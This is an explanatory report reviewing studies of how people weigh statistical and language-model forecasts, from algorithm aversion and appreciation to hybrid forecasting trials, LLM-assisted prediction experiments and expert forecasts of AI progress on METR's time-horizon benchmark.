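The weight of 0.14 in these examples comes from a trial in which people forecast probabilities, not dates. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) studied volunteers on SAGE, a platform built for the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. The organizers recruited them through blogs, websites and other forecasting platforms and assigned them at random to two groups. Both groups saw a chart of historical data for each question, and the treatment group also saw a statistical forecast with a 95% interval.

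The forecasts came from ARIMA, a standard method that extrapolates a series from its past values and past forecast errors. A typical question was what the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the dollar would be on 29 June 2018. People divided their probability among two to five possible answers, and questions stayed open for 53 days on average. The study lasted about seven months.

The competition had two trials, and Abeliuk and colleagues do not specify which one supplied their data. It was probably the first. Beger and Ward (2018) date that trial to 2018 and list volunteers among its participants, which fits the exchange-rate question and the unpaid recruits. The model forecasters saw was therefore a simple extrapolation from 2018, and some of its forecasts were worse than those people made without it.

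The platform recorded no forecasts from before people saw the model's prediction, so Abeliuk and colleagues inferred them from the control group. They estimated α for each question over successive periods and found an average of 0.86. The spread of the forecasts supports this estimate. The average variance was 0.073 in the control group and 0.052 in the treatment group (the paper's notation swaps the groups, but its text describes a decrease). If everyone used the same weight, these variances would imply an α of about 0.84.

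More skilled forecasters relied on the model more. The researchers measured skill on 126 separate questions that had no model forecasts, and split people into a better and a worse half. In their main regression, α was 0.85 for the better half and 0.93 for the worse half, so the better forecasters put about twice as much weight on the model. These values apply to questions where the model did not confirm the group's view, which is why their average is slightly above 0.86.

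A model forecast confirmed the control group's view if it was closer to certainty in the same direction. If the control group gave an outcome 70%, a model forecast of 85% confirmed that view, but a forecast of 60% did not, even though it was also above 50%. Confirmation raised the weight forecasters put on the model by about 0.06. The effect was 0.08 among less skilled forecasters and 0.04 among more skilled ones, for whom it was only marginally significant. If AI experts behave the same way, someone who gives AGI a 20% chance by 2035 will put more weight on a model forecast of 10% than on one of 30%.

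Skilled forecasters were also better at judging when the model would help. Abeliuk and colleagues measured a model's helpfulness by the share of control-group forecasters who did worse than it. As helpfulness rose, skilled forecasters increased their reliance on the model about three times as much as less skilled ones, whose increase was too small to distinguish from zero. The study cannot show whether spotting good models made people more accurate or whether more engaged forecasters were better at both.

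People also relied on the model less after it had done badly on earlier questions. They gave it more weight when its forecast was further from the control group's, which matters for AI timelines because these gaps are often large there. All these factors together explained less than a fifth of the variation in α.

The evidence on anchoring is much weaker. Abeliuk and colleagues expected anchoring to make the model less influential on uncertain questions, where forecasters in the control group disagreed more. They report the reverse, but the coefficient in the main regression was only −0.011, with a standard error of 0.010, and it was not significant at the 5% level in any version. This gives little reason to think that uncertainty changed how much weight forecasters gave the model. The result also cannot rule out anchoring, which requires a different kind of test.

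The researchers simulated how forecasts would have changed if people had relied on the model more or less than they did. More reliance would have improved forecasts on questions where the model beat at least half the control group, but it would have worsened forecasts on the other questions by a larger amount. They concluded that, with models of that quality, people were right to rely mostly on their own views unless they had strong reasons to expect the model to do better.

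### Confidence in oneself or distrust of the model

An α near 1 has more than one explanation. Suppose an expert thinks that her own date and the model's are both unbiased and that their errors are independent. If her typical error is s years and the model's is m years, the most accurate weight on her own estimate is

α = m² / (s² + m²)

An expert who expects to be wrong by 4 years, and the model by 10, should give her own forecast a weight (α) of 0.86. An expert who expects to be wrong by 10 years, and the model by 25, should use the same weight. The first is very sure of her forecast, while the second is fairly unsure of hers but thinks the model is much less accurate. Both would move their medians toward the model's by the same share of the gap, but the second would end up with a wider range, because the typical error of her combined forecast would be 9.3 years, compared with 3.7 for the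 first.

Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not distinguish forecasters' high confidence in their own views from low trust in the model. The difference matters because an expert who distrusts the model might change her mind after seeing its track record, while an overconfident expert would need to see her own track record.

Experts may already know the model a survey shows them, which is especially likely with AI timelines. If an expert has studied the time-horizon trend for months, her initial estimate already includes that evidence, so she has no reason to change it when the survey shows her the trend. A researcher would then record a weight of zero for a model that influenced her a great deal. To detect this, the survey would have to ask which models she already knows, as well as record her initial estimate.

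### Aversion after seeing mistakes

Distrust has been the more common explanation since *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies with 2,367 participants. In three, participants acted as admissions officers and used information such as test scores and work experience to predict how well business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. In the other two, participants ranked U.S. states by number of airline passengers.

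Four of the studies varied whether participants first saw the model's results on practice questions, the results of human forecasts, both or neither. Participants then chose whether the model or a human would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. The human was the participant in most of the studies and another person in one.

The model's forecasts were more accurate than the human forecasts in every study. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error on the student task and 90–97% more on the airline task. But in all four studies, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Of the 741 people across the five studies who saw both the model's results and the human results, 610 saw the model do better.

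People lost more confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes than they lost in themselves after seeing their own. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that was not statistically significant.

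The effect was not always large. In the biggest study, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen its results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had seen its results, including its mistakes.

Dietvorst and colleagues also gave people an all-or-nothing choice, so α could only be 0 or 1. Someone who wanted to give the model 40% of the weight would probably have chosen her own forecasts, and the study would have counted this as a rejection. An expert answering a timeline question can move her forecast as far toward the model's as she likes. That probably makes her less averse to using the model, since Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

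### Appreciation before any feedback

Logg and colleagues directly measured how much weight people gave advice by recording their estimates before and after they saw it. Everyone within an experiment received the same number, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw the advice, 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. In other experiments, people forecast song rankings and whether one stranger would find another attractive.

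| Task | Weight on advice labeled as an algorithm's | Weight on advice labeled as human |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a man in a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song's position in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Photograph again, mostly with students | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Each time, people moved further toward the algorithm's advice than toward human advice. But when Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers expected, on average, that people would give more weight to human advice.

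These results are consistent with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose control groups were also willing to use an algorithm before they had seen it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone the model's past performance, and 66% of participants chose the model's estimate over their own. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the model's.

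People gave more weight to algorithms than to human advisers, but often less than the evidence justified. Someone who receives an estimate from one equally accurate person should generally give it a weight of 0.5, but Logg and colleagues report that people in earlier research usually gave it 0.30 to 0.35. In a further experiment with 671 people, some saw the estimate of one random participant and gave it a weight of 0.24. Others saw an algorithm's estimate based on 314 participants and gave it 0.34, although they would have done best to abandon their own guess almost entirely.

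The figures are still well above the 0.14 in Abeliuk's trial. One likely reason is that the advice was better, since it averaged many people's estimates. Logg's participants also had to answer again immediately after reading the advice, which may have encouraged them to change their answers, whereas volunteers on SAGE could look at the chart and ignore the model's line.

### Experts and distant dates

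Logg and colleagues provide the closest evidence on experts. They recruited 70 national security professionals, most of them U.S. government employees or contractors, and 301 members of the public. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and forecast three events: Tesla's car deliveries, sanctions in response to a cyberattack, and whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a given date. The public again gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave less than 30% weight to advice from either source.

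The professionals were just as skeptical of human advice, so confidence in their own judgment explains their skepticism better than a dislike of algorithms does. This skepticism made their forecasts somewhat less accurate. The public did better than the professionals when both groups were told the advice came from an algorithm, and about as well when they were told it came from humans. But this comparison rests on only three events, and for one of them the advice was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to sanctions that were later imposed. The comparison therefore can't establish how much weight an expert should give a model.

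AI researchers may respond differently from security professionals because they understand models better. The evidence is mixed. In the first photograph experiment, people who were more comfortable with numbers gave more weight to the algorithm. In the experiment with professionals, those who said they were more familiar with algorithms took less advice of any kind. The label may also matter less to AI experts, because they often know who built a timeline model and may judge it by their opinion of those people.

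A reasonable guess is that an AI expert who sees an unfamiliar timeline model for the first time would give its forecast a weight of 0.1 to 0.3. This guess is based on the trial with volunteers and the experiment with security professionals, neither of which involved AI or dates decades away.

On long-range questions, AI experts resemble Logg's participants because the feedback that produced aversion is delayed. Logg and colleagues note that some financial, climate and political forecasts also take years or decades to check. However, experts do see models miss shorter-range predictions, and they see the published dates change. Some will count a revision from 2029 to 2028 as a mistake, even if new data justified it. It is an open question whether they then give the model less weight.

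A standing panel that sees a new version of the model every year would face this problem repeatedly. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites studies in which early mistakes by an algorithm led people to rely on it too little later. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them medical, and only 51 dealt with changes in behavior over repeated use. They recommend trials in which some people start and stop receiving assistance at different times, some always have it, and some never do. On a timeline panel, this design would separate the effect of first seeing a model from the effect of getting used to it.

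## Whether seeing model numbers improves accuracy

Judging whether a forecaster was right to move toward a model's prediction requires questions with known answers, because the size of the move doesn't show whether it improved accuracy. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition's second trial, which ran from April to November 2019, had 398 such questions. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for SAGE, the platform that Abeliuk and colleagues also studied. The questions covered subjects such as exchange rates, flu cases, battle deaths and the price of gasoline in Nairobi, so applying the results to AI timelines means extrapolating from other fields.

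### The 2019 trial

Each question had two to five possible answers and stayed open for 87 days on average. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. They earned $20 for a weekly session of at least five forecasts and could win small prizes for accuracy. SAGE's researchers assigned 547 people at random to three arms:

- **Data** (190 people): a chart of past values for the quantity in question.
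- **Data plus model** (158 people): the same chart with an ARIMA forecast, the simple statistical extrapolation that SAGE's volunteers had also seen.
- **Adjustable model** (199 people): the chart and forecast, with controls for changing the type of model, the data it used and the forecast itself.

The third arm tested Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it. Charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 of the 398 questions, so people in all three arms had neither for the other 221.

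A control group of 538 people from the same pool of workers answered the questions without charts or models. The competition's evaluators ran this group on a different platform.

The competition used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for all possible answers. It runs from 0 to 2, and a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. Each day a question was open counted equally, which rewarded people for being right early.

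SAGE's researchers combined the individual forecasts by formula and could submit up to 100 versions for each question, 40 of them official. The hybrid system's best official version scored 0.3065 and the control group's scored 0.3398, so the hybrid system's error was about 10% lower. The gain was 0.126 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. Benjamin and colleagues report, as their main result, that a hybrid system was more accurate than a human-only baseline.

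### Where the advantage came from

The result does not show that seeing a model made people more accurate, because the two systems differed in several other ways. SAGE recommended questions to its users based on their past performance and interests, which alone improved scores by up to 7% compared with a simpler ordering. Some of its users also received training. Most importantly, SAGE's winning formula used the control group's forecasts as well as those of its own users, giving it a pool of 1,085 people, about twice as many as the control group had. Averaging more people's forecasts cancels more of their individual errors, so the larger pool could have produced a better score even if nobody had seen a model.

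Benjamin and colleagues estimated the contribution of each part by backcasting, which means applying different formulas to the forecasts after the outcomes were known.

| What the formula used | Advantage over the best control version | Share of the full advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Control group's forecasts, combined by SAGE's method | 0.010 | 31% |
| The same method, with SAGE users' forecasts added | 0.032 | 97% |
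| The same again, with machine forecasts added | 0.033 | 100% |

Almost a third of SAGE's advantage over the control came from a better way of combining the same human forecasts. SAGE's method pushed the combined probabilities toward 0% or 100% less strongly than the control's, especially early in the trial. Adding SAGE's users contributed two-thirds of the advantage. Any benefit from showing model predictions is part of that two-thirds, along with the benefit of having 547 more forecasters, 190 of whom never saw the predictions.

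Entering machine forecasts directly into the formula accounted for only about 3% of the advantage. The formula gave a machine forecast the weight of eight average forecasters on questions with a time series and four on the rest, which is little influence in a pool of this size. The machine forecasts mattered more when the researchers simulated a smaller pool by removing people at random. This made the combined forecast less accurate, but the loss was smaller when machine forecasts were included. Expert panels on AI are often closer in size to this smaller pool. METR's pilot survey on AI acceleration, for instance, had 18 participants.

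Benjamin and colleagues also separately analyzed the questions for which their strongest model had produced a forecast. The combined forecasts of people who could see models had Brier scores 6% better than those of people who could not. This is the trial's most direct estimate of how seeing a model affected a group's combined forecast. Adding machine forecasts by formula improved scores by a further 2–3%. Neither gain was statistically significant by itself, so the 6% difference is compatible with no effect.

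### What individual forecasters gained

The individual scores are less favorable to showing forecasters the model numbers. Because some questions were much harder than others, Benjamin and colleagues standardized the scores on each question to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with negative scores being better than average. A quarter of the scores in each arm were at least as good as the number in the last column.

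| Arm | Mean | Median | Best quarter begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, on another platform | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Data | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Data plus model | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Adjustable model | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The control group had the best mean and median, although it saw neither charts nor models. This does not necessarily mean that charts and models did harm, since the platforms differed in many ways. Benjamin and colleagues cite earlier research in which seeing a time series made people's forecasts less erratic. But the table does not support the idea that an average forecaster on SAGE did better than one without its aids.

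The data arm and the data-plus-model arm make a fairer comparison, because forecasters were randomly assigned to them and the only planned difference was the model forecast. The model forecast improved the mean score by 0.012 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. The median improved by 0.042 and the cutoff for the best quarter of scores by 0.065. The worst scores must have become worse, since the mean barely moved while the better scores improved. Consistent with this, the spread of scores was wider in the data-plus-model arm, at 1.143 compared with 0.987.

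Benjamin and colleagues conclude that model forecasts help skilled forecasters but not average ones. The largest gain was on questions with charts, where skilled forecasters who saw the model scored −0.618, compared with −0.545 in the control group. This fits Abeliuk and colleagues' finding that better forecasters were better at judging when to rely on a model. However, the table ranks forecasters only by their scores in the same trial. If some people followed the model closely and others ignored it, scores could spread out in both directions for reasons that have little to do with skill. Abeliuk and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring skill on separate questions, but their result is more about how much people relied on the model than about how accurate they became.

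Averages over all 398 questions also dilute any effect, because fewer than half had a model forecast to display. These overall scores can be misleading. Users of the adjustable model had the best mean of the three SAGE arms but did not do well on the questions with charts, so their lead must have come mostly from questions without them. They also rarely used the controls. If randomly assigned groups can differ by 0.05 without any help from the display, the smaller gap between the data arm and the data-plus-model arm is no evidence of a benefit.

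### Knowing when to follow the model

The models were accurate enough that they could have helped people forecast. On 153 questions, Benjamin and colleagues compared two statistical models with people who had not seen machine forecasts. Both models did better than the average human forecast and slightly worse than the best formula for combining the human forecasts.

The models and people also made their worst mistakes on different questions. The best model's scores had a correlation of only 0.3 with those of the best human combination. In principle, a forecaster who knew which questions suited the model could have beaten both by following it only on those questions.

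Nobody found a reliable way during the trial to predict whether the model or the people would do better. Benjamin and colleagues tested many features of the questions and data, and none clearly predicted it. Near the end, when many outcomes were known, they trained an algorithm to recognize the model's bad forecasts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.69 at spotting forecasts clearly worse than giving every answer the same probability, but only 0.60 at spotting forecasts that would beat the best combination of human forecasts.

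A forecaster on the platform had less information than this algorithm, and an expert looking at an AI timeline model has even less because the arrival date of AGI is not yet known.

Bad data caused many of the model's worst forecasts. Some official sources revised their past figures after SAGE had collected them, and technical faults made some event counts wrong. These errors were hard to find without rebuilding a series by hand. In hindsight, Benjamin and colleagues would have covered fewer questions and checked the data more carefully. They also point out that their system often had only a few hours to produce a forecast from a new source, so a model that people had developed for one subject might do better. People have developed AI timeline models in this way, but those models lack the resolved questions that SAGE's team used to discard its weaker models.

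### The 2018 trial

In the competition's first trial, seeing a model forecast seemed to make people slightly less accurate, while seeing a chart made them slightly more accurate. Beger and Ward, who built the statistical forecasts, found this by analyzing 48,931 forecasts on 156 questions and adjusting for the type of question and the type of participant. One group had no aids, another saw a chart, and a third saw a chart with a model forecast.

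The design had problems. Too few volunteers were active, so the organizers added paid workers from Mechanical Turk several weeks into the trial, but only to the first and third arms. The chart-only arm had only volunteers, who were more accurate than the paid workers. Software faults also caused the quality of the displayed forecasts to change over time.

Readers can use Beger and Ward's average scores (lower is better) to check the arms against each other, because 101 of the questions had no data to display. On those questions, forecasters in every arm had the same information.

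| Participants and display | Questions without data | Questions with a chart and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, no aids | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Volunteers, chart | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Volunteers, chart and model | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Paid workers, no aids | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Paid workers, chart and model | 0.45 | 0.38 |

Volunteers in the chart arm did better than those without aids by 0.05 both on questions with charts and on questions without them, so the charts seem to have made no difference. Volunteers in the model arm did worse than those without aids by 0.07 on questions where they saw no model and by 0.04 on questions where they saw one. They were apparently weaker forecasters to begin with, and the gap was slightly smaller when they saw a model. Among paid workers, the model arm did as well as those without aids on questions where they saw no model and better by 0.01 on questions where they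 saw one.

This rough calculation uses rounded averages, and one cell has only 274 forecasts. The two sets of questions may also have differed in ways that affected some arms more than others. Still, the calculation removes most of the reason to think the display did harm. Beger and Ward's regression controlled for whether a forecaster was a volunteer but not for their arm, so differences between the groups of volunteers could be mistaken for effects of charts and models.

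The effects of what people saw, what kind of question they answered and whether they volunteered were all tiny. Together, these factors explained about 1% of the variation in scores.

The model scored 0.39, well behind the volunteers on the same questions. It did better than people on counts such as killings by Boko Haram and data breaches, where someone had to add up individual events to see a trend. People did better on oil production, food prices and financial series. The model may have done better on event counts because it did work that most people would not do themselves. If so, a model is most likely to help an AI expert when it processes evidence that she has not examined.

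### Superforecasters and the hybrid systems

Good Judgment claims that 100 superforecasters beat hybrid systems that combined machine learning with forecasts from more than 1,000 people, according to Longterm Wiki's *The Superforecasters Track Record*. If true, this would make the hybrid systems' success less impressive. The claim comes without scores or the name of the competition, though the size of the crowd would fit the 2019 trial.

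In *Superforecasters*, a white paper for Good Judgment, Karvetski (2021) compared the company's superforecasters with members of its open forecasting site on 108 questions that both groups answered. On days when both made forecasts, the average superforecaster's error was 36% lower. When Karvetski combined each group's forecasts, the superforecasters' error was 25% lower (0.146 compared with 0.195).

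That is much larger than the 6% improvement among SAGE users who could see a model. The two percentages come from different questions and crowds, and the white paper is the company's analysis of its own product. It also doesn't mention the hybrid competition, so it cannot confirm the claim about beating those systems. But an organization would probably gain more from recruiting good forecasters than from showing a simple statistical model to average ones.

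Neither source addresses whether superforecasters would have been more accurate if they had seen the model forecasts. The comparison is between superforecasters and a system that relied on ordinary people, so the difference in skill could hide a benefit from the model forecasts.

### Language model assistants

Forecasters must interpret a statistical model's number themselves, whereas a language model can also generate an explanation and replies to their objections. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested whether such help makes people more accurate. In November 2023 they recruited 1,152 people online, of whom 991 passed an attention check and used their assistant. Each person made six forecasts for the end of December and could type in any number.

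Schoenegger and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three assistants. Two of them ran on GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models available, without internet access. The researchers instructed one of these two to reason like a superforecaster, starting from base rates and giving uncertainty ranges. They instructed the other, which they call the "noisy" assistant, to neglect base rates and be overconfident, so that its advice would be poor.

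The third assistant, the control, was DaVinci-003, an older and weaker model instructed not to make forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues gave the control group an assistant because people without one might not have put effort into the task. The study therefore has no group of people working alone. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out that all the assistants made people's forecasts worse, though they think it unlikely.

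The table gives each group's average error, measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors on that question. The last two columns show the errors of the two GPT-4 Turbo assistants when the researchers asked them for a forecast directly.

| Question | Control | Superforecasting assistant | Noisy assistant | Superforecasting assistant's own forecast | Noisy assistant's own forecast |
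|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 6% too low | 13% too high |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 20% too high | 471% too high |
| Bitcoin network's computing speed | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | 49% too low | 57% too high |
| Commercial flights worldwide | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 4% too low | 46% too high |
| AI papers posted in December | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 55% too low | 322% too high |
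| Dollar–ruble exchange rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 15% too low | 70% too high |
| Average of all six | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 | | |

The superforecasting assistant reduced the average error by 24%. The noisy assistant, which the researchers had deliberately designed to give bad advice, reduced it by 28%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the noisy assistant seemed to help as much as the superforecasting one.

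Part of the explanation is the Bitcoin question, which asked for the network's computing speed. Many people seem to have entered something closer to the price of a bitcoin, which is a far smaller number. The median answer in the noisy group was about 100,000 times higher than in the others, and so closer to the truth. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the noisy assistant by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned to exclude the question, so they treat this result as exploratory.

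Even then, the bad assistant helped a good deal. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder. A simpler explanation is that many participants had little idea how large the answer should be. Few people know whether there are closer to ten thousand or a million commercial flights a day. An assistant whose forecast is 46% too high is a great help to someone who might otherwise be wrong by a factor of ten.

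The researchers had planned to trim extreme errors only in the control group, but extreme answers also occurred outside it. On some questions, these outliers made the groups' average errors differ by up to a factor of a thousand, so the researchers trimmed extreme errors in every group.

Each group's median forecast is better evidence for the simpler explanation, because a few extreme answers barely affect it. Without the Bitcoin question, the median forecasts had an average error of 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.28 with the noisy one. The noisy assistant thus nearly doubled the median's error, even though it made the average individual more accurate. With the Bitcoin question included, the noisy group's medians had the lowest error, at 0.41, compared with 0.55 for the control group and 0.52 for the superforecasting group. Schoenegger and colleagues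 conclude that the assistants had no consistent effect on the crowd's accuracy.

Unlike most of these participants, an AI expert answering a timeline question already has a rough range of plausible dates, so an assistant would seldom prevent a mistake of the Bitcoin kind. The effect on the medians is probably a better guide to how an assistant would change the expert's forecast. It suggests a modest benefit from a good assistant and real harm from a bad one.

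The study's findings on who benefits also differ from the 2019 trial's. Less skilled and more skilled participants gained about equally from the assistants. But Schoenegger and colleagues measured skill with only three short questions, on which people gave their own forecasts and guessed the average forecast of others. They could easily have missed a difference with such a crude measure.

GPT-4 Turbo is now three years old, and the best newer systems roughly match superforecasters on short-range questions. Better advice should make forecasters more accurate, but it also leaves them less to add. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting to chess, where they say a human partner could still improve a computer's play between 1994 and 2004 but not afterwards.

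### A pilot with newer models

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, a July 2026 preprint, is unusual in measuring people without AI, people with AI and the AI alone on the same pool of questions. The 30 questions came from the prediction market Polymarket and resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Each three-person team answered ten of them, drawn at random. Teams in the hybrid condition could consult one of four language models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro.

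Vivienne Ming, who ran the study, afterwards sorted people in the hybrid condition into three types by how they had used the model. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100.

| Forecasters | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
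| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The people who checked an existing guess scored worse than the 25 they would have got by answering 50% to every question. Ming's notes suggest that they used the model to confirm what they already thought. This is a warning for timeline surveys that ask for a forecast and then show a model, because they also invite people to look for confirmation. But the group had only nine people, and they were not randomly assigned to a way of working, so the study cannot show that checking a guess causes bad forecasts.

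People in the hybrid group who reasoned back and forth with the model did better than any of the four models alone. They were more curious, more open to being wrong and better at taking another person's perspective than the rest of the group. Ming states that they matched or exceeded the market, but their average of 3.8 is slightly worse than the market's 3.5. The questions were live contracts with public prices, and the study did not control when people made their forecasts relative to changes in the market, so some of the accuracy could have come from the prices.

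The data also warrant caution. One participant had a Brier score below zero, which is impossible for a squared error, and Ming excluded that person. The scores of the 35 people without AI also vary surprisingly little. Their 95% confidence interval, from 14.4 to 15.0, implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. Different teams answered different sets of ten questions, so luck with the questions should have produced much more variation. Ming notes the low variance and describes the findings as preliminary, with a larger preregistered study in preparation.

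### Better than which alternative?

The pilot's averages still illustrate why the choice of comparison matters. Across all three styles, the 42 people who had access to AI scored about 13.6 on average. That is slightly better than the 14.7 for people working alone, so an organization that compared only these two groups would conclude that access to AI had helped.

The models alone scored 5.5, so the same organization would have done far better using only their forecasts. Most people in the hybrid condition made the model's good forecast worse. A plain average of one unaided person's forecast and one model's would also have beaten the aided forecasters. It would have scored no worse than the mean of the two separate scores, (14.7 + 5.5) / 2 = 10.1, assuming the teams' questions were about as hard as the full set.

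When a model is more accurate than a person, people with access to the model often appear to do worse than the model does alone. Ming cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone among the studies that found this with capable models. Schoenegger and colleagues cite medical research in which combining human and AI judgment did not improve diagnoses.

A forecaster who is already better than the model can beat it without gaining anything from seeing it. In the 2018 trial, volunteers who saw the model scored 0.32 on those questions, better than the model's 0.39 (lower is better). But volunteers without any aids did better still, scoring 0.28.

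The clearest gains over unaided or weakly aided forecasts came when people lacked basic information that the model could supply, such as the rough size of a quantity. There is less evidence that people can improve on the model, and it comes mainly from nine people in the pilot. None of these trials shows that forecasters who see a model reliably do better than a simple average of their unaided forecasts and the model's output. To beat that average, they would have to recognize when the model is wrong, which SAGE's researchers could barely do with hundreds of resolved questions.

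An AI expert may therefore benefit most from seeing the evidence behind the model's date. Schoenegger and colleagues describe an earlier system, Human Forest, that let people choose comparable past events from a database and see how often the outcome had occurred. Those forecasters did better than statistical models. Timeline questions have few comparable past events, but an expert who sees measured time horizons or spending figures can at least judge whether they are new to her, which is hard to do with a date alone.

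## Forecasts of AI progress made with models and trends in view

Experts who see measured time horizons still have to decide how far to extend the trend. Several groups have forecast AI progress with access to such trends or to a timeline model, and some of their predictions can now be checked. Because none of these cases is a randomized trial, they show how accurate the forecasts were but not how much the trend or model contributed.

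### The expert panel and METR's benchmark

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) put AGI at 2050. In the same survey, open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, respondents also forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach on METR's benchmark by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

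The institute's published highlights include the 1.5-hour baseline but do not describe what else, if anything, panelists saw with the question. They may have seen only that number, or also METR's chart and doubling times. The chart was well known, so many of the AI experts probably knew it anyway.

A trend extrapolation gives higher numbers. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of 4 months and Lifland 4.5. METR considers the trends for 50% and 80% horizons very similar, so the same rates can serve for both. At 4.2 months, or 128 days, the horizon doubles almost exactly twice in the 255 days from 20 April to the end of December:

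1.5 × 2^(255/128) = 6.0 hours

The same formula gives the doubling time that each group's median implies.

| Estimate | Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend since 2024 | 89 days | 11 hours |
| Doubling every 4.2 months | 128 days | 6.0 hours |
| Superforecasters' median | 209 days | 3.5 hours |
| METR's original seven months | 213 days | 3.4 hours |
| Experts' median | 216 days | 3.4 hours |
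| Public's median | 255 days | 3.0 hours |

The experts' median almost exactly matches an extrapolation of METR's original estimate of a seven-month doubling time, which METR had replaced with faster estimates in January. The experts could therefore have taken the trend into account and still given a low answer. Some may have extended the outdated trend, and others may have started from the faster rate and expected it to slow. Newer data would help the first group but might not change the second group's forecasts.

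The panel also had good reasons to answer below 6 hours. The question depended on what METR would measure, and METR skips some models and needs at least one to two weeks for each evaluation. But counting from the day the survey opened favors the panel, because the record-holding model was already out. If it had come out two months earlier, a 4.2-month doubling time would give about 8 hours.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This left the experts' median only 10% above the record, almost eight months before the forecast date. A search in December 2026 found no later value for the 80% horizon, although METR has tested newer models since. The medians will very probably prove too low, but the size of the error is not yet known.

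The panel's answers to a second question do not fit any steady trend. The question was when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, and the median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Even at the old seven-month doubling time, the 80% horizon would pass eight hours in September 2027. An expert who expected 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and 8 hours at the end of 2030 would have to expect the doubling time to lengthen from 7 months to 39 from then on.

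A slowdown that sharp would need an explanation. It seems more likely that many panelists answered the two questions without working out what one answer implied for the other. The medians can also come from different people, and "eight hours or more" may have made panelists think of much longer tasks.

The panelists' broader views had changed only slightly. In mid-2025 and again in this survey, they rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century and level 9 a technology of the millennium. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

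*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes one person's forecast, which started from METR's trend and adjusted it upwards to 24 hours. According to a follow-up, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the forecast already seemed clearly too conservative by early March, within two months of being made. The forecaster understood the trend well and expected it to speed up, but apparently still adjusted too little.

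### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a longer test. Its forecasts date from 2022, before METR's trend existed, though some teams had read Cotra's biological anchors report. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. Four of those 38 concerned AI achievements: scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts), and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

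| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

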